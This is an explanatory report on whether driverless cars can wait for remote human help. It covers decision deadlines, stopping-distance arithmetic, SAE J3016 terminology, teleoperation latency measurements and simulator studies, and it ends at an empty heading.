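# Synchronous and asynchronous decisions in autonomous driving, and whether the car can wait for a remote human

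## What does it mean for a decision to wait for a human?

A driverless car's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that steer, brake and monitor the road. Companies that run these cars also employ people in distant offices, who can look through the car's cameras and help when the ADS meets a situation it cannot resolve alone. Their help is slow compared with how quickly traffic changes, because a message has to reach the office, someone has to pick it up, look at the scene and decide, and then the answer has to travel back.

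Only some driving decisions leave time for all that. If a child runs into the road, the car has to brake at once. If the car is standing in an airport pick-up bay and its software cannot tell which of two exits is open, the decision can wait a minute, which delays the passenger by a minute.

A *synchronous* decision is one the system must make before a deadline set by outside events, which in driving is usually seconds away or less. An *asynchronous* decision can wait for slow outside input because the system is safe in the meantime.

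Software engineers use the same two words differently, to describe whether a program thread waits for a response. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous service clients*, from the documentation for the robot software toolkit ROS, defines a synchronous call as one that stops its thread from doing anything else until a response arrives, which can take any length of time. ROS's developers recommend asynchronous calls, which let the thread continue. Siemens's *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous* makes the same distinction and adds that the caller can set a timeout. If no result arrives in that time, the caller treats the call as failed and continues.

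Engineers use *synchronous* and *asynchronous* to describe what the caller does during the wait, not how long the wait can safely last. *Blocking* and *non-blocking* are clearer terms. After a blocking request, the system waits for an answer before it proceeds, while after a non-blocking request it carries on.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Real-time computing is the study of computer systems whose results must be on time as well as correct. Its practitioners sort deadlines by what happens when a system misses one.

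Missing a hard deadline even once counts as a failure, and often a disaster, as with a heart pacemaker. With a firm deadline, a late result is worthless, but an occasional miss does no lasting damage. For example, a satnav instruction that comes just after the turning is useless, but the driver can take the next one. With a soft deadline, a late result loses value gradually, as a takeaway meal does when it is delivered late.

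Puschner (2024) distinguishes hard from soft real-time systems in lecture slides at TU Wien, and the distinction fits driving well. The environment sets the pace of a hard real-time system, while the computer sets the pace of a soft one. Hard systems typically work on a scale of milliseconds, and soft systems on a scale of seconds. The encyclopedia article *Real-Time Systems* calls a system "non-real-time" if it has no deadline, even if its users would like a fast response.

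Driving decisions can have hard, firm or soft deadlines. An emergency stop in front of an obstacle has a hard deadline. Advice about which lane to take past roadworks has a firm one, provided the ADS can get past without it. A passenger waiting to leave in a parked car imposes a soft deadline, which counts as asynchronous because a delay tries the passenger's patience and costs money but hurts nobody. The kind of deadline can change during the wait. For example, a car stopped in a traffic lane may at first only annoy the drivers behind it, but then an ambulance may need to get past.

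### The waiting test

A decision can wait for a person if the answer will arrive before the deadline, or if the system can take a safe action that removes the deadline.

For the first case, let *R* be the response time, meaning the whole time from the vehicle's request to the delivered answer. It is a sum:

*R* = latency out + time in the queue + time for the person to read and decide + latency back

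Latency is the time a message takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote person. A decision can wait for that person if *R*, the time needed to get an answer, is less than *D*, the time left until the answer must arrive. *D* is shorter than the time until the event itself because the car still has to carry out the answer. For example, if a lane ends 20 seconds ahead and a calm merge takes 8 seconds, the answer has to arrive within 12 seconds.

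For a hard deadline, *R* has to be the longest response time that can occur, not the usual one. RPTU's *About Real-time*, a page from a German technical university, compares this to wading across a river, where safety depends on the deepest point rather than the average depth. An office that answers in ten seconds on average but occasionally takes ninety cannot guarantee meeting a hard deadline of thirty seconds.

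The second case depends on a *holding action*, which is what the system does while it waits, such as staying stopped or driving on slowly. Puschner describes a *fail-safe* system as one with a safe state that it can reach when something goes wrong, and gives train signalling as the example. Trains can stop and stay stopped, but an aircraft in flight has no such safe state. A car is somewhere in between, since standing still is fairly safe in a side street but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

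Choosing a holding action is itself a synchronous decision. To wait safely for a human's answer, the car has to decide on its own to slow down, or to pick a spot and stop, before any remote person has seen the scene.

Whether a decision has a deadline and whether the request blocks are separate questions, so four combinations are possible.

| | Blocking request | Non-blocking request |
|---|---|---|
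| **Deadline (synchronous decision)** | The car has stopped on a level crossing in front of an object and will not move until a person identifies it. The next train sets the deadline. | The car is nearing roadworks and sends a query about which lane the cones close. It keeps driving, and picks a lane itself if no answer comes in time. |
| **No deadline (asynchronous decision)** | The car has stopped on a quiet street in front of what may be an empty bag, and stays there until a person identifies it. | The car is driving along a clear route and sends a query about whether a closed road elsewhere has reopened, for use on later trips. |

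A car should avoid making a blocking request under a deadline, because it does nothing while the train keeps coming. But the object, the question and the kind of request are the same at the level crossing as on the quiet street. Whether a question is synchronous or asynchronous therefore depends on where the car is, and nobody can tell from the question alone.

A programmer would call the request on the quiet street synchronous because it blocks, although the decision behind it is asynchronous. But the request blocks only the trip. The ADS keeps holding the brakes and monitoring the traffic, much as a program's other threads can run while one waits.

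The roadworks query resembles one in *Fleet response* (2024), Waymo's account of remote support for its robotaxis. Waymo says the ADS keeps using the information it has while a query is open, and a change in the scene may resolve the problem before anyone answers. It describes this as part of the design and reports no measurements of how often it happens. The design still has a clear advantage, because a late answer does little harm if the car did not depend on it.

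### Why ask a person at all?

Designers accept the trouble of waiting for a human mainly because roads produce situations that the software's developers did not foresee or could not train it for. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that a driving system can often detect such a corner case itself, and that a remote person can then resolve it. This approach fails when the system misreads a scene with full confidence, because it then sends no request.

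The cost of errors also matters, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let *p* be the chance that the software's own choice is wrong, and *q* the chance that the choice is still wrong after a person has checked it. If an error costs *C* and each second of waiting costs *c*, a check is worth having when

(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *c* × *R*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 5%, *q* is 1%, and an error does as much harm as an hour's delay. The check then justifies a wait of up to 144 seconds (4% of 3,600). Where an error could injure someone, *C* is far larger and a much longer wait is justified. The formula assumes that the car is safe while it waits, so it applies only once a decision has passed the waiting test. Waiting also helps only if the person's check lowers the chance of error, so *q* must be smaller than *p*.

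Remote help also has a commercial motive. A car that cannot work out what to do may need someone to drive out and fetch it. *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* (AutoVision News) presents remote help as a way to avoid that expense and delay.

The remaining reason to wait for a human is accountability. A person who approved a move can explain it afterwards to the police or a court. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard better known as J3016, lists acting as the "responsible agent" toward police, emergency services and other authorities among the possible tasks of a fleet operator. But that task falls to the fleet's operations as a whole and does not require a person to approve each move, so accountability alone is a weak reason to hold up a car at a junction.

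### The vocabulary of SAE J3016

Engineers, regulators and companies mostly take their terms from J3016, whose current definitions date from 2021. Some wording may change, because work on a new edition of the technically equivalent ISO text began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

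The *dynamic driving task* is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and when to travel. An ADS, in the strict sense, is a system that can perform this entire task on a sustained basis, though not necessarily everywhere. Its *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as slow motorway traffic in fair weather.

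J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At both Levels 3 and 4, the ADS performs the whole dynamic driving task within its domain, but Level 3 also requires a person to stand by as the "fallback-ready user". When a Level 3 system fails or is about to leave its domain, it issues a request to intervene. According to SAE International, the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after that request. The request is therefore non-blocking, but the person must respond before a deadline.

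At Level 4 the ADS also handles the failure. When the trip cannot or should not continue, it can bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, without any response from a user. In terms of the waiting test, the maker of a Level 4 vehicle claims that the vehicle can reach a holding action without human help.

SAE International applies the distinction strictly, classifying a feature as Level 3 if it relies even occasionally on a remote person to perform this fallback. But manufacturers assign the levels themselves, based on what they designed the feature to do, and according to the standard itself, no complete set of tests could verify the assignment.

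In *remote assistance*, the distant person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS still performs the whole driving task. In *remote driving*, the distant person performs part or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time, and has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. SAE International avoids the popular word "teleoperation" because its definition varies across the literature. Bogdoll and colleagues likewise found no common taxonomy for remote human input across the fields that use it.

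The British standards body, BSI, has moved the boundary between remote driving and remote assistance. In March 2022, its vocabulary defined remote driving much as J3016 does. Since April 2023, it has also counted monitoring the road from afar "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving (BSI, 2023). BSI's definition of remote assistance excludes any such intervention. Under this wording, the role depends on the urgency of the task rather than the equipment, so a person who only watches a screen and has touched no control is already driving if they are watching in order to step in at once.

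The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles separates the roles differently. As quoted by the French government's transport directorate (DGITM, 2024), it bars a "remote intervention operator" from driving the vehicle and requires the ADS to continue performing the driving task.

### Three layers of driving decisions

J3016 also uses a division of driving from a 1985 paper by the psychologist John Michon. He split driving into strategic work (choosing a route), tactical work (choosing manoeuvres) and operational work (controlling the vehicle), which run at very different speeds. *Modeling Driver Behavior* (Salvucci, 2006) uses the same division.

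Route choice covers whether, when and where to travel, and which roads to take. A driver or dispatcher can usually take minutes to decide, or decide the day before. Manoeuvre choice covers overtaking, changing lanes and choosing a suitable speed. In moving traffic, a driver has perhaps a few seconds to decide, because gaps between vehicles close.

Vehicle control consists of the small, constant corrections to steering, brake and accelerator that keep a car in its lane, and the sudden ones that avoid an obstacle. SAE International calls these reactions "split-second". According to Markkula (2014), most models of routine driving assume that drivers adjust steering and pedals continuously, with a delay of about 0.2 seconds between seeing and acting. Models of near-accidents typically assume a single burst of braking or steering, with no correction along the way. Neither kind of model includes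 a pause in which the driver could consult anyone.

Route choice is thus almost inherently asynchronous, and vehicle control is synchronous. Remote assistance, as J3016 defines it, covers neither. The definition excludes direct control of the vehicle, as well as instructions about destinations and departure times, even where the employee giving them also provides remote assistance. Remote assistance is therefore mostly about manoeuvres, such as choosing a path around roadworks or judging whether an object in the lane is a bag. The car has seconds to settle such a question while moving, but may have much longer if it has stopped in a good place.

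## How long can a moving car wait before it must act?

A moving car can put off a decision about something in its path only while it still has room to stop or steer around it. The room it needs depends on its speed, how hard it can brake and how long it takes to start braking.

### Stopping distance

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v*, in metres per second, when an obstacle appears. For the first *t* seconds the car carries on as before, because the driver or the software has yet to react, and it covers a distance of *vt*. It then brakes at a constant rate *a*, in metres per second squared (m/s²). This means that it loses *a* metres per second of speed every second and stops after *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so the braking takes *v*/2 × *v*/*a* = *v*²/2*a* metres. The stopping distance *d* is the sum:

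*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

With braking at 7 m/s², the formula gives these distances:

| Speed | Braking alone | Total with 0.25 s delay | Total with 0.5 s delay | Total with 5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 4.1 m | 6.0 m | 7.9 m | 42 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 17.5 m | 21.4 m | 25.3 m | 96 m |
| 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 60.3 m | 67.6 m | 74.8 m | 206 m |

At 35 mph, the car travels about 3.9 m in a quarter of a second and 78 m in five seconds. Doubling the speed doubles the distance traveled during the delay and quadruples the braking distance. But even at 65 mph, a car with a five-second delay covers most of its total stopping distance before the brakes come on.

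Braking at 7 m/s² is a hard stop on a dry road. *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) reports an average deceleration of 22.8 feet per second squared, or about 7 m/s², for drivers in urban and low-speed crashes and near-crashes. Most cars can brake at least that hard in an emergency, according to *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration. The guide's figure for ice is about 1.5 m/s², which lengthens the braking distance at 35 mph from 17.5 m to 83 m.

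### Time to collision and the deadline

*Time to collision* is the time left until two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction. It equals the gap between them divided by the speed at which that gap is closing. A car driving at 35 mph towards a stationary object 50 m away has a time to collision of 3.2 seconds.

The car has to act sooner than that, because braking takes time too. Rearranging the stopping formula gives the longest delay that still lets the car stop in front of a stationary object *s* metres ahead:

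*D* = *s*/*v* − *v*/2*a*

Here *s*/*v* is the time to collision and *v*/2*a* is the allowance for braking. This *D* is the deadline from the waiting test, after which the car has to brake without an answer. With braking at 7 m/s², the deadlines are:

| Speed | Object 20 m ahead | 50 m ahead | 100 m ahead | 200 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 2.1 s | 6.0 s | 12.6 s | 25.8 s |
| 35 mph | 0.2 s | 2.1 s | 5.3 s | 11.7 s |
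| 65 mph | too late | too late | 1.4 s | 4.8 s |

A car at 65 mph that first detects an obstacle 50 m ahead hits it at about 27 mph even if it starts braking immediately. The time a car has to act depends on how far away it can detect an obstacle, so a bend, a hill crest, fog or a parked van shortens that time, just as extra speed does. Slowing down lengthens it, although the car uses up some of the distance while it slows.

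### How quickly people brake

Road engineers call a driver's delay in responding the *perception-reaction time*. The National Academies' *Key Components of Sight Distance* divides it into the time to see something, the time to recognise it and decide what to do, and the time to begin the response, such as moving a foot to the brake pedal.

Drivers react much faster when they expect a hazard. In the test-track studies that Savolainen and colleagues collected, drivers who knew something was coming took 0.55 to 0.78 seconds on average to react. In three roadside studies from the 1980s, drivers who did not know that anyone was watching took 1.2 to 1.3 seconds on average to react to an unexpected signal. The slowest 5% took at least 2.35 to 2.5 seconds, depending on the study.

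More recent figures come from a US project that recorded over 3,400 drivers on ordinary roads. In the project's crashes and near-crashes, Savolainen and colleagues found a mean reaction time of 1.3 seconds, with one driver in ten taking longer than 2.2 seconds. They also list a separate analysis of 159 cases from 2020, in which the average was 1.5 seconds but 5% took more than 8.4 seconds.

To calculate how far ahead a driver must be able to see, US road designers assume the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance*, from the Texas road design manual, gives this as the standard value. The figure is deliberately cautious, since FHWA puts normal reaction times at 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. Designers also assume gentle braking of about 3.4 m/s². They therefore require 250 feet (76 m) of visible road at 35 mph, while FHWA estimates that an average driver can stop in 135 feet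 (41 m).

NCHRP's *Acceleration, Deceleration, and Stopping Sight Distance Criteria for Geometric Design*, by Savolainen and colleagues, recommends lowering the reaction time to 2.2 seconds and proposes its values for future editions of the national design guide.

All these figures are for braking, a simple response. Road designers allow much more time where a driver has to make sense of a complicated scene. *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019), the national guide from AASHTO, the association of US state highway departments, allows 14.0 to 14.5 seconds for a change of speed, path or direction on an urban road. At 35 mph, a car covers about 220 m in that time. Remote agents mostly get these harder questions, so even with no network delay or queue, they would often need more time than a moving car has.

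### How quickly the software reacts

An ADS also has a reaction time. *COLA* (2023), a study of delays in Level 4 systems, defines it as the sum of three parts: the wait for the next sensor frame after the hazard appears, the computing time for perception, prediction and planning, and any time the new frame spends waiting for the computer to finish earlier work. A camera that takes ten frames a second can add up to 0.1 seconds before any computing starts. The third part varies with the computer's workload, so an ADS, like an office of remote agents, can be much slower at its worst than on average.

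Published measurements come mainly from research vehicles and simulators. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports 277 milliseconds from sensing to action for a student team's driverless race car, and cites 600 to 700 milliseconds as typical for human drivers. A race track marked with cones is far simpler than a city street, so the race car's time is weak evidence of how fast a robotaxi recognises a half-hidden pedestrian.

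The software also has to refresh its commands many times a second. The research system in *Beyond Planning* (2026) runs 20 times a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each cycle, and perception takes about 16 of them. *SWIFT* (2026) describes a system with a fast path that produces driving commands in about 110 milliseconds, using a stored picture of the surroundings. A full update of that picture takes about 940 milliseconds. The car keeps driving during the update, so the update is a non-blocking request inside the vehicle.

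The same researchers tested what happens if every command arrives late. They ran the system on 220 simulated routes with different delays:

| Delay | Driving score (out of 100) | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% |

With a 500-millisecond delay, the score was 50.2. The longer delays in *SWIFT* also made the system decide less often, so the test does not distinguish the harm caused by stale commands from the harm caused by infrequent ones.

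The limit was sharper in another simulation, reported in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026). The models completed at least 91% of their routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay. At 200 milliseconds, they completed no more than about 8%, and between 83% and 100% of runs ended in a collision. The exact limit depends on the software and the test, but in both experiments it was well under the time a person needs to read a question.

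These experiments delayed every command, so they are good evidence about vehicle control, but they do not rule out waiting for advice about a route or manoeuvre.

### A formal rule for safe distance

Time to collision can be misleading in ordinary traffic. If two cars travel 5 m apart at the same speed, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes hard, the rear car will probably hit it.

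Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, deals with this case. It asks how large the gap must be for the rear car to avoid a crash if the front car brakes as hard as it can. In the notation of *VLM-CASE* (2026), the minimum gap is:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*āρ*² + (*v* + *āρ*)²/2*b* − *v*<sub>L</sub>²/2*b*<sub>L</sub>

The rear car's speed is *v* and its response time is *ρ*. During that time it may accelerate at up to *ā*, and afterwards it brakes at rate *b*. The front (lead) car travels at *v*<sub>L</sub> and brakes at up to *b*<sub>L</sub>. The formula's first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward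 as it stops. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Response time has a large effect on the gap the rear car must keep. Suppose both cars are travelling at 35 mph and can brake at 7 m/s², and the rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s². The required gap is zero with no response time, about 10 m with half a second, and about 133 m with five seconds. Part of the increase comes from assuming that the rear car may keep accelerating for the whole five seconds, which a sensibly designed car would not do while waiting for advice.

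When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a "proper response". *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a car too close to the one in front must brake at no less than a set minimum rate. A similar rule covers sideways distance. The response time *ρ* includes only the software's delay if the ADS makes the proper response on its own, but it has to include the whole wait for a remote person if the car brakes only after that person approves.

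RSS is deliberately cautious. *ScenePilot* (2026) points out that it can require more room than a car needs to avoid a collision, because it assumes the car keeps accelerating during the response time and then brakes only weakly. A car can therefore break the rule without being about to crash. The basic formula also assumes that the car can see what is ahead, so *VLM-CASE* adds a margin that grows as speed rises and visibility worsens.

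Regulators use related formulas. According to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the safety model in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets the reaction time at 0.75 seconds. That is enough time for software or an attentive driver to respond, but not for the car to contact a remote operator.

### The Santa Monica collision

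At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, is examining the crash as case HWY26FH008. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the car and a school camera.

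The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling empty at 17 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit, past five vehicles queued in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The robotaxi braked but struck her near its right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

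The remote agent became involved only after the impact, when, according to the NTSB, the agent called the emergency services from Novi, Michigan, and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. If it braked at a steady 7 m/s², it slowed over about 0.7 seconds and 3.6 m, and needed another half metre to stop. If it had kept moving at 17 mph while waiting five seconds for advice, it would have travelled 38 m.

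Waymo also says that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A driver who braked at the same rate as the software but started about 0.3 seconds later would have hit her at that speed. The comparison starts both drivers in the same situation, but a careful person might have driven past a school more slowly at drop-off time.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school with children about (*ODI Resume*, 2026, the notice that opened the investigation). A slightly lower speed could have mattered, because braking distance increases with the square of speed. A car doing 15 mph could have stopped completely in the distance that the robotaxi used to slow from 17 mph to 6, if it had braked at the same point and equally hard. The crash happened about 12 m beyond the end of a 15 mph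 zone.

Braking for the girl was a synchronous decision that only the ADS could make in time. But people can decide days in advance how fast the car should drive past a school in the morning, and check that decision as much as they like. In this way, people can influence a fast decision by setting the conditions under which the car will have to make it.

### Other road users, and the car that has stopped

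Other people's movements can shorten the deadline without warning. Two cars approaching each other at 35 mph from 100 m apart have a time to collision of 3.2 seconds, half of what either would have with a stationary object at that distance. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) notes that when a car cuts in from the next lane, a wider sideways gap gives the other car more time to react before their paths meet.

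A merge can become dangerous faster than a remote person could follow. *LAVQA* (2025), a study of people helping self-driving cars over a delayed connection, includes a merge in which the collision risk rose from low to its peak in about 0.3 seconds. With a delay of 400 milliseconds, the first sign of danger appeared 0.48 seconds late, after the risk had peaked. In a right-turn scenario with delays of 300 milliseconds or more, the system never registered a high risk before the collision. An answer that fits the picture the person saw can therefore be wrong by the time it reaches the car.

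Once the car has stopped, its own motion no longer sets a deadline, but other vehicles still can. A driver who approaches the stopped car at 65 mph, takes 1.3 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 98 m to stop. One who takes 2.2 seconds to react needs about 124 m. If the car has stopped just round a bend, where other drivers can see it only from 80 m away, neither can stop in time.

Stopping carries some risk even in a normal place. In September 2026, a passenger car rear-ended a Waymo robotaxi stopped at a red light in Atlanta, according to a crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. A passenger in the robotaxi reported moderate injuries. A car waiting in a traffic lane for a remote answer could be hit in the same way, possibly where other drivers have less reason to expect a stopped vehicle.

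A stopped car can also do harm by blocking the road, which crash statistics don't capture. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. The article notes that the study counted only collisions and left out dangers such as robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles.

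## Can a person drive the car over a network link?

A car that has stopped in a dangerous place needs to move, even if its software cannot find a way out. A person in a distant office could steer it to the kerb over the mobile network. This is called remote driving, as distinct from remote assistance.

While the car is stopped, the decision about where to move it may be able to wait. But once a remote person starts to drive, the picture from the car has to reach them, and their command has to get back, before each steering or braking correction is due.

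### Where the time goes

Remote driving is a loop. A camera captures the road, a computer in the car compresses the video, and the mobile network carries it to the office (the uplink). A computer there decodes and displays it. The remote driver sees something, decides what to do, and turns a steering wheel or presses a pedal. The command travels back to the car (the downlink), where motors turn the wheels or apply the brakes.

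Engineers divide the equipment's share of the delay into two parts. *Glass-to-glass latency* is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the screen. *Motion-to-motion latency* is the time between a movement of the remote steering wheel and the matching movement of the car's steering wheel.

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both parts on a research car in Luxembourg. They put motion sensors on the two steering wheels, a light in front of the camera and a light sensor on the screen, and used GPS to synchronise the clocks. The car was parked, and the remote driver's station was in a nearby building. Over a commercial 5G network, the average times were:

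| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Camera captures a frame and passes it to the car's computer | 120 ms |
| Car's computer prepares the video | 39 ms |
| Video crosses the network | 15 ms |
| Office computer processes the video | 11 ms |
| Screen displays the frame | 8 ms |
| **Glass-to-glass latency** | **193 ms** |
| Office computer reads the steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Office computer prepares the command | 10 ms |
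| Command crosses the network | 10 ms |
| Car's computer processes the command | 10 ms |
| Car's steering system responds | 270 ms |
| **Motion-to-motion latency** | **306 ms** |
| **Total, without the human reaction** | **499 ms** |

(The command stages add up to 305 ms because of rounding.) The researchers could not measure the camera and the steering system directly. They subtracted the stages they could measure or estimate from the total, so any error in those stages affects the two largest figures.

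The network accounts for only about 25 of the 499 milliseconds, so a network with no delay would have shortened the loop by 5%. Switching from 4G to 5G reduced the median total from 516 to 498 milliseconds. A faster camera and a more responsive steering system would help much more.

The human reaction comes on top. Drivers in crashes and near-crashes took 1.3 seconds on average to react, according to the road data in the previous section. If a remote driver reacts equally fast, the whole loop takes about 1.8 seconds. With braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distances are:

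| Speed | Driver in the car (1.3 s) | Remote driver (1.8 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1.2 m | 1.7 m |
| 10 mph | 7.2 m | 9.5 m |
| 35 mph | 38 m | 46 m |
| 65 mph | 98 m | 113 m |

This calculation assumes that the brakes respond as slowly as the steering did in Luxembourg, but they may be faster. It also assumes that a person reacts to a screen as quickly as to the road itself, when reactions to a screen may be slower.

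In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) measured a glass-to-glass latency of 150 to 160 milliseconds in a laboratory in Modena, Italy. They added 18 to 20 milliseconds for 5G and concluded that remote driving is feasible on real city streets. But their total leaves out the time the command takes to travel back and the car takes to respond. Adding the motion-to-motion latency measured in Luxembourg would bring it to about 480 milliseconds. They also give 100 to 150 milliseconds as the usual target for the whole loop, and their video alone takes at least that long.

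Better equipment can reduce the video delay. *Low latency communication over commercially available LTE and remote driving* (2022) reports round trips of under 50 milliseconds for high-definition video over an ordinary 4G network. The camera took 60 frames a second, and the table of delays includes an allowance of 17 milliseconds for capturing a frame, compared with the 120 milliseconds attributed to the camera in Luxembourg.

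### Steady delay, varying delay and a lost link

A steady delay is the easiest to handle, because a remote driver can learn to steer a little early. When the delay varies, steering takes effect sooner on one bend than on the next. If the link fails, the car has no driver unless its own software takes over.

Video software can hide small variations in delay by storing frames briefly and showing them at even intervals. This makes the delay steadier but longer, since faster frames have to wait for slower ones.

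Latency measurements on real networks vary widely. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites urban driving tests in the US with an average 4G latency of 82 milliseconds, and a separate study that found values of up to 358 milliseconds. For *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (2023), Neumeier measured mobile networks from moving cars in Germany. He concluded that remote driving was possible in principle, but that the networks varied too much for it to be reliable at all times.

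Ordinary mobile networks also favour downloads, because most customers download far more than they upload, but a remotely driven car has to upload video continuously. *Remote driving of autonomous vehicles*, an article from the University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies, makes this point about commercial 5G, which researchers at the university tested with a car in central Minneapolis.

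Some of the data never arrives. Cauchi and colleagues drove around Modena at an average of 30 km/h (19 mph) while sending video over 5G and over a short-range radio link to roadside units. On most of the route, 5G delivered nearly all data packets, but this fell to about 90% at some complex junctions and between tall buildings. In a few places, the connection was intermittent.

Losing 10% of packets can damage far more than 10% of video frames. If a frame fills ten packets and each packet independently has a 90% chance of arriving, only about 35% of frames arrive complete (0.9¹⁰). Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the exact share will differ. The sender can add spare data so the office can rebuild missing packets without requesting them again, as the 2022 system did.

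In Modena, the roadside radio was faster than 5G for 97% of packets, but it worked only near the roadside units. Cauchi and colleagues therefore recommend 5G for general coverage, with roadside radio at critical junctions. A second link helps most when the two links are unlikely to fail in the same place.

### How delay affects driving

Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven US companies in February 2026 about the remote staff who support their driverless vehicles. His office's resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, warns that research suggests a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

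In a 2019 experiment by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, 28 people drove in a simulator, with tasks that included weaving between pylons, parking and driving through a double curve. According to a summary by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, a delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving. At 300 milliseconds, driving was clearly worse in difficult tasks such as weaving between pylons, but often still tolerable in simpler or slower ones.

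The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the Senate report. It shows that 300 milliseconds of delay can make people drive worse, especially when they have to steer precisely, but it did not measure the risk of a crash on a public road. It also tested remote driving, so it does not establish how much delay is acceptable when a remote person advises a car that drives itself.

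The participants also found driving more demanding as the delay grew, and lost confidence in remote driving during the study. However, a varying delay did not consistently make their driving worse. Cauchi and colleagues cite other research in which people coped better with short, steady delays than with highly variable ones. It probably matters how large the variations are and how quickly they come, so the average delay alone is a poor guide to whether a link is good enough.

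Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested longer delays in a Munich simulator with 25 participants, most of them from a university. Each person drove five routes containing hazards such as roadworks, pedestrians and a faulty level crossing. The researchers added either 100 or 300 milliseconds to the equipment's existing delay of 413 milliseconds, and also varied the video quality.

With the longer delay, participants reversed the direction of their steering more often, a sign that they were making more corrections. They also had an estimated 2.3 times as many crashes (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.6), but crashes were too rare for a study of this size to show whether the longer delay increased them.

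Average speed was a poor warning sign. With 300 milliseconds of added delay and medium video quality, it stayed within 2 km/h of the average in the best conditions. With the same delay and poor video quality, the researchers could not establish that the two speeds were equivalent.

The researchers also suggest monitoring the remote driver's heartbeat for signs of overload. But their heartbeat data is weak support for such a system, because the results table shows both heart rate and the time between heartbeats rising with delay, which is impossible with a steady pulse.

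The Munich experiment compared total delays of about 500 and 700 milliseconds. Both are long, so a small difference in results between them would not prove that either was safe. Even with 100 milliseconds added, participants crashed about 0.28 times per drive when the video was poor. The routes packed many hazards into a short distance, so this figure is not a crash rate for ordinary roads.

Remote drivers can partly make up for delay by taking more time. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment with remotely controlled ground vehicles, in which longer delays increased the time needed for the task but did not significantly affect driving performance. The effect of delay was larger for difficult tasks, such as moving through confined spaces. A stranded robotaxi may need to do this, for example to get around a fire engine.

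*Operating in the Unknown* (2025) reports a simulator experiment on latency. Participants performed well enough overall, but those who noticed a change in latency without being told about it seemed more frustrated. Displaying the current delay would be a simple remedy. The researchers conclude that remote driving still needs studies in real traffic, where mistakes have consequences that a simulator cannot reproduce.

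These experiments do not give a single safe limit. Provost and colleagues cite one threshold of 170 milliseconds. They also cite a 2002 paper about multiplayer computer games, in which performance declines from 100 milliseconds and becomes unacceptable after 500. A sensible limit for a car depends on its speed, the space around it and how precisely the driver has to steer.

### Ways to compensate

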